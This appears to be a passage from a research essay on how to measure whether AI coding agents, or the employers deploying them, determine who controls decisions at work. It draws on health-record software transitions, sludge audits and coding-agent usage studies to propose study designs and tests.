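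Research on hospitals that switched software shows other problems such a study could face. In *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues (2023) reviewed 40 publications on these switches. Most of the studies of clinical care covered a single site or a small system. In 23 of the 40 publications, the new system was also more capable, so any effect could come from the general improvement rather than the change in design. One of the better studies, at the Intermountain health system, tracked 41 measures monthly for six and a half years and compared four hospitals and 39 clinics that had switched with two hospitals and ten clinics that had not yet switched. An employer that introduces an agent one office at a time could provide the same kind of comparison.

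### What it costs workers to reverse a setting

Researchers could also ask workers to try to regain control of a decision, and record how long it takes, who has to agree, and what the workers give up in return. In Claude Code, a programmer can leave auto mode with a keyboard shortcut, and an administrator can turn the mode off for a whole organisation. The more that regaining control depends on the vendor rather than the worker or employer, the more the loss of control is an effect of design.

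*Crowdsourcing Electronic Health Record Improvements at Scale* comes close to such a record. A health system in the American Midwest collected 556 requests from staff for changes to its records software in 2019 and 2022. Of the 271 requests that the team judged feasible and dealt with, 44% needed only training, because the software could already do what the person wanted. Staff can therefore lose a choice because nobody has told them it exists. Another 19% of the requests needed a quick fix, and 27% needed substantial new work.

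The team rejected almost a quarter of the fully documented requests as impossible. That category covered both limits set by the organisation's own policies and limits fixed in the software, and a study of control would have to separate the two. To measure the smaller obstacles, researchers could adapt the "sludge audit", which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in *Sludge Audits* as a way for organisations to catalogue the burdens that paperwork and other frictions place on people. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* draws principles for such audits from ten cases in government.

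Spontaneous requests are a biased sample, since people with a strong union may ask for more and people who fear their manager may ask for nothing. Researchers should have every workplace attempt the same list of reversals. People may also leave a change in place even when it is easy to reverse. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning default, users could restore the old level with a short command, and the company added notices to remind them, but most kept the new default.

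### What to measure, and for how long

For a sample of tasks, researchers should record who started each one, who approved the result, who could overrule whom and whether they did, and who had to answer for mistakes. The first three determine the share of decisions shown in the invented tables. Answering for mistakes belongs in a separate column, because a worker who takes the blame for an agent's decision has not gained control. Consultation before the tool arrives should not count as a decision, because the employer that consults its staff would then score higher by definition.

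Software logs can supply only part of this. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that agents wrote 55% of the lines of code that users saved, and it classes a session as "vibe coding" when the agent wrote more than 99% of those lines. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) uses the same phrase for giving an agent full authority over the code and its internal design. A session in which a programmer specifies every function and rejects three drafts may fit the first definition but not the second. Researchers would also need to interview programmers and managers about a sample of tasks, preferably within a day or two of the work.

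The measurements should begin several months before the tool changes and continue for at least a year afterwards. At the first US veterans' hospital site to adopt a new records system, *Assessing Electronic Health Record (EHR) Use during a Major EHR Transition* found that the time clinicians spent on records fell steeply over the first four months and more gradually until the twelfth. At Intermountain, emergency department waiting times rose and took up to a year to recover. A one-month trial of an agent would mostly measure people learning to use it. Over a year, though, the vendor will probably replace the underlying model, so both designs should receive each new model on the same day.

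### Results that would count against each position

Researchers should decide in advance how large a difference matters, for example ten points. The view that design embodies control would be hard to defend if the shares of programmers using the same tool differed by more than ten points between employers, and chance could not explain the difference. The view that tools leave control open would fail if programmers' shares fell by more than ten points when their employers switched from the assistant to the agent, even though those employers wanted to protect programmers' say and used every available setting to do so.

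To test the view that design sets limits, researchers could read the agent's documentation, try its settings, and predict the largest share of decisions that a willing employer could leave to programmers. If they predicted 20% and programmers at one company made 50%, as in the first invented table, they would have been wrong about the limit. It would count against the general view if such predictions kept failing, or if employers could leave as large a share of decisions to programmers under restrictive designs as under permissive ones.

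If programmers at both companies scored 20 with the agent, the researchers could ask the companies to try to raise the score. The low score was the employer's choice if a manager could raise it in an afternoon by changing who writes the requests, and the product's limit if neither company could raise it without asking the vendor for a new feature.
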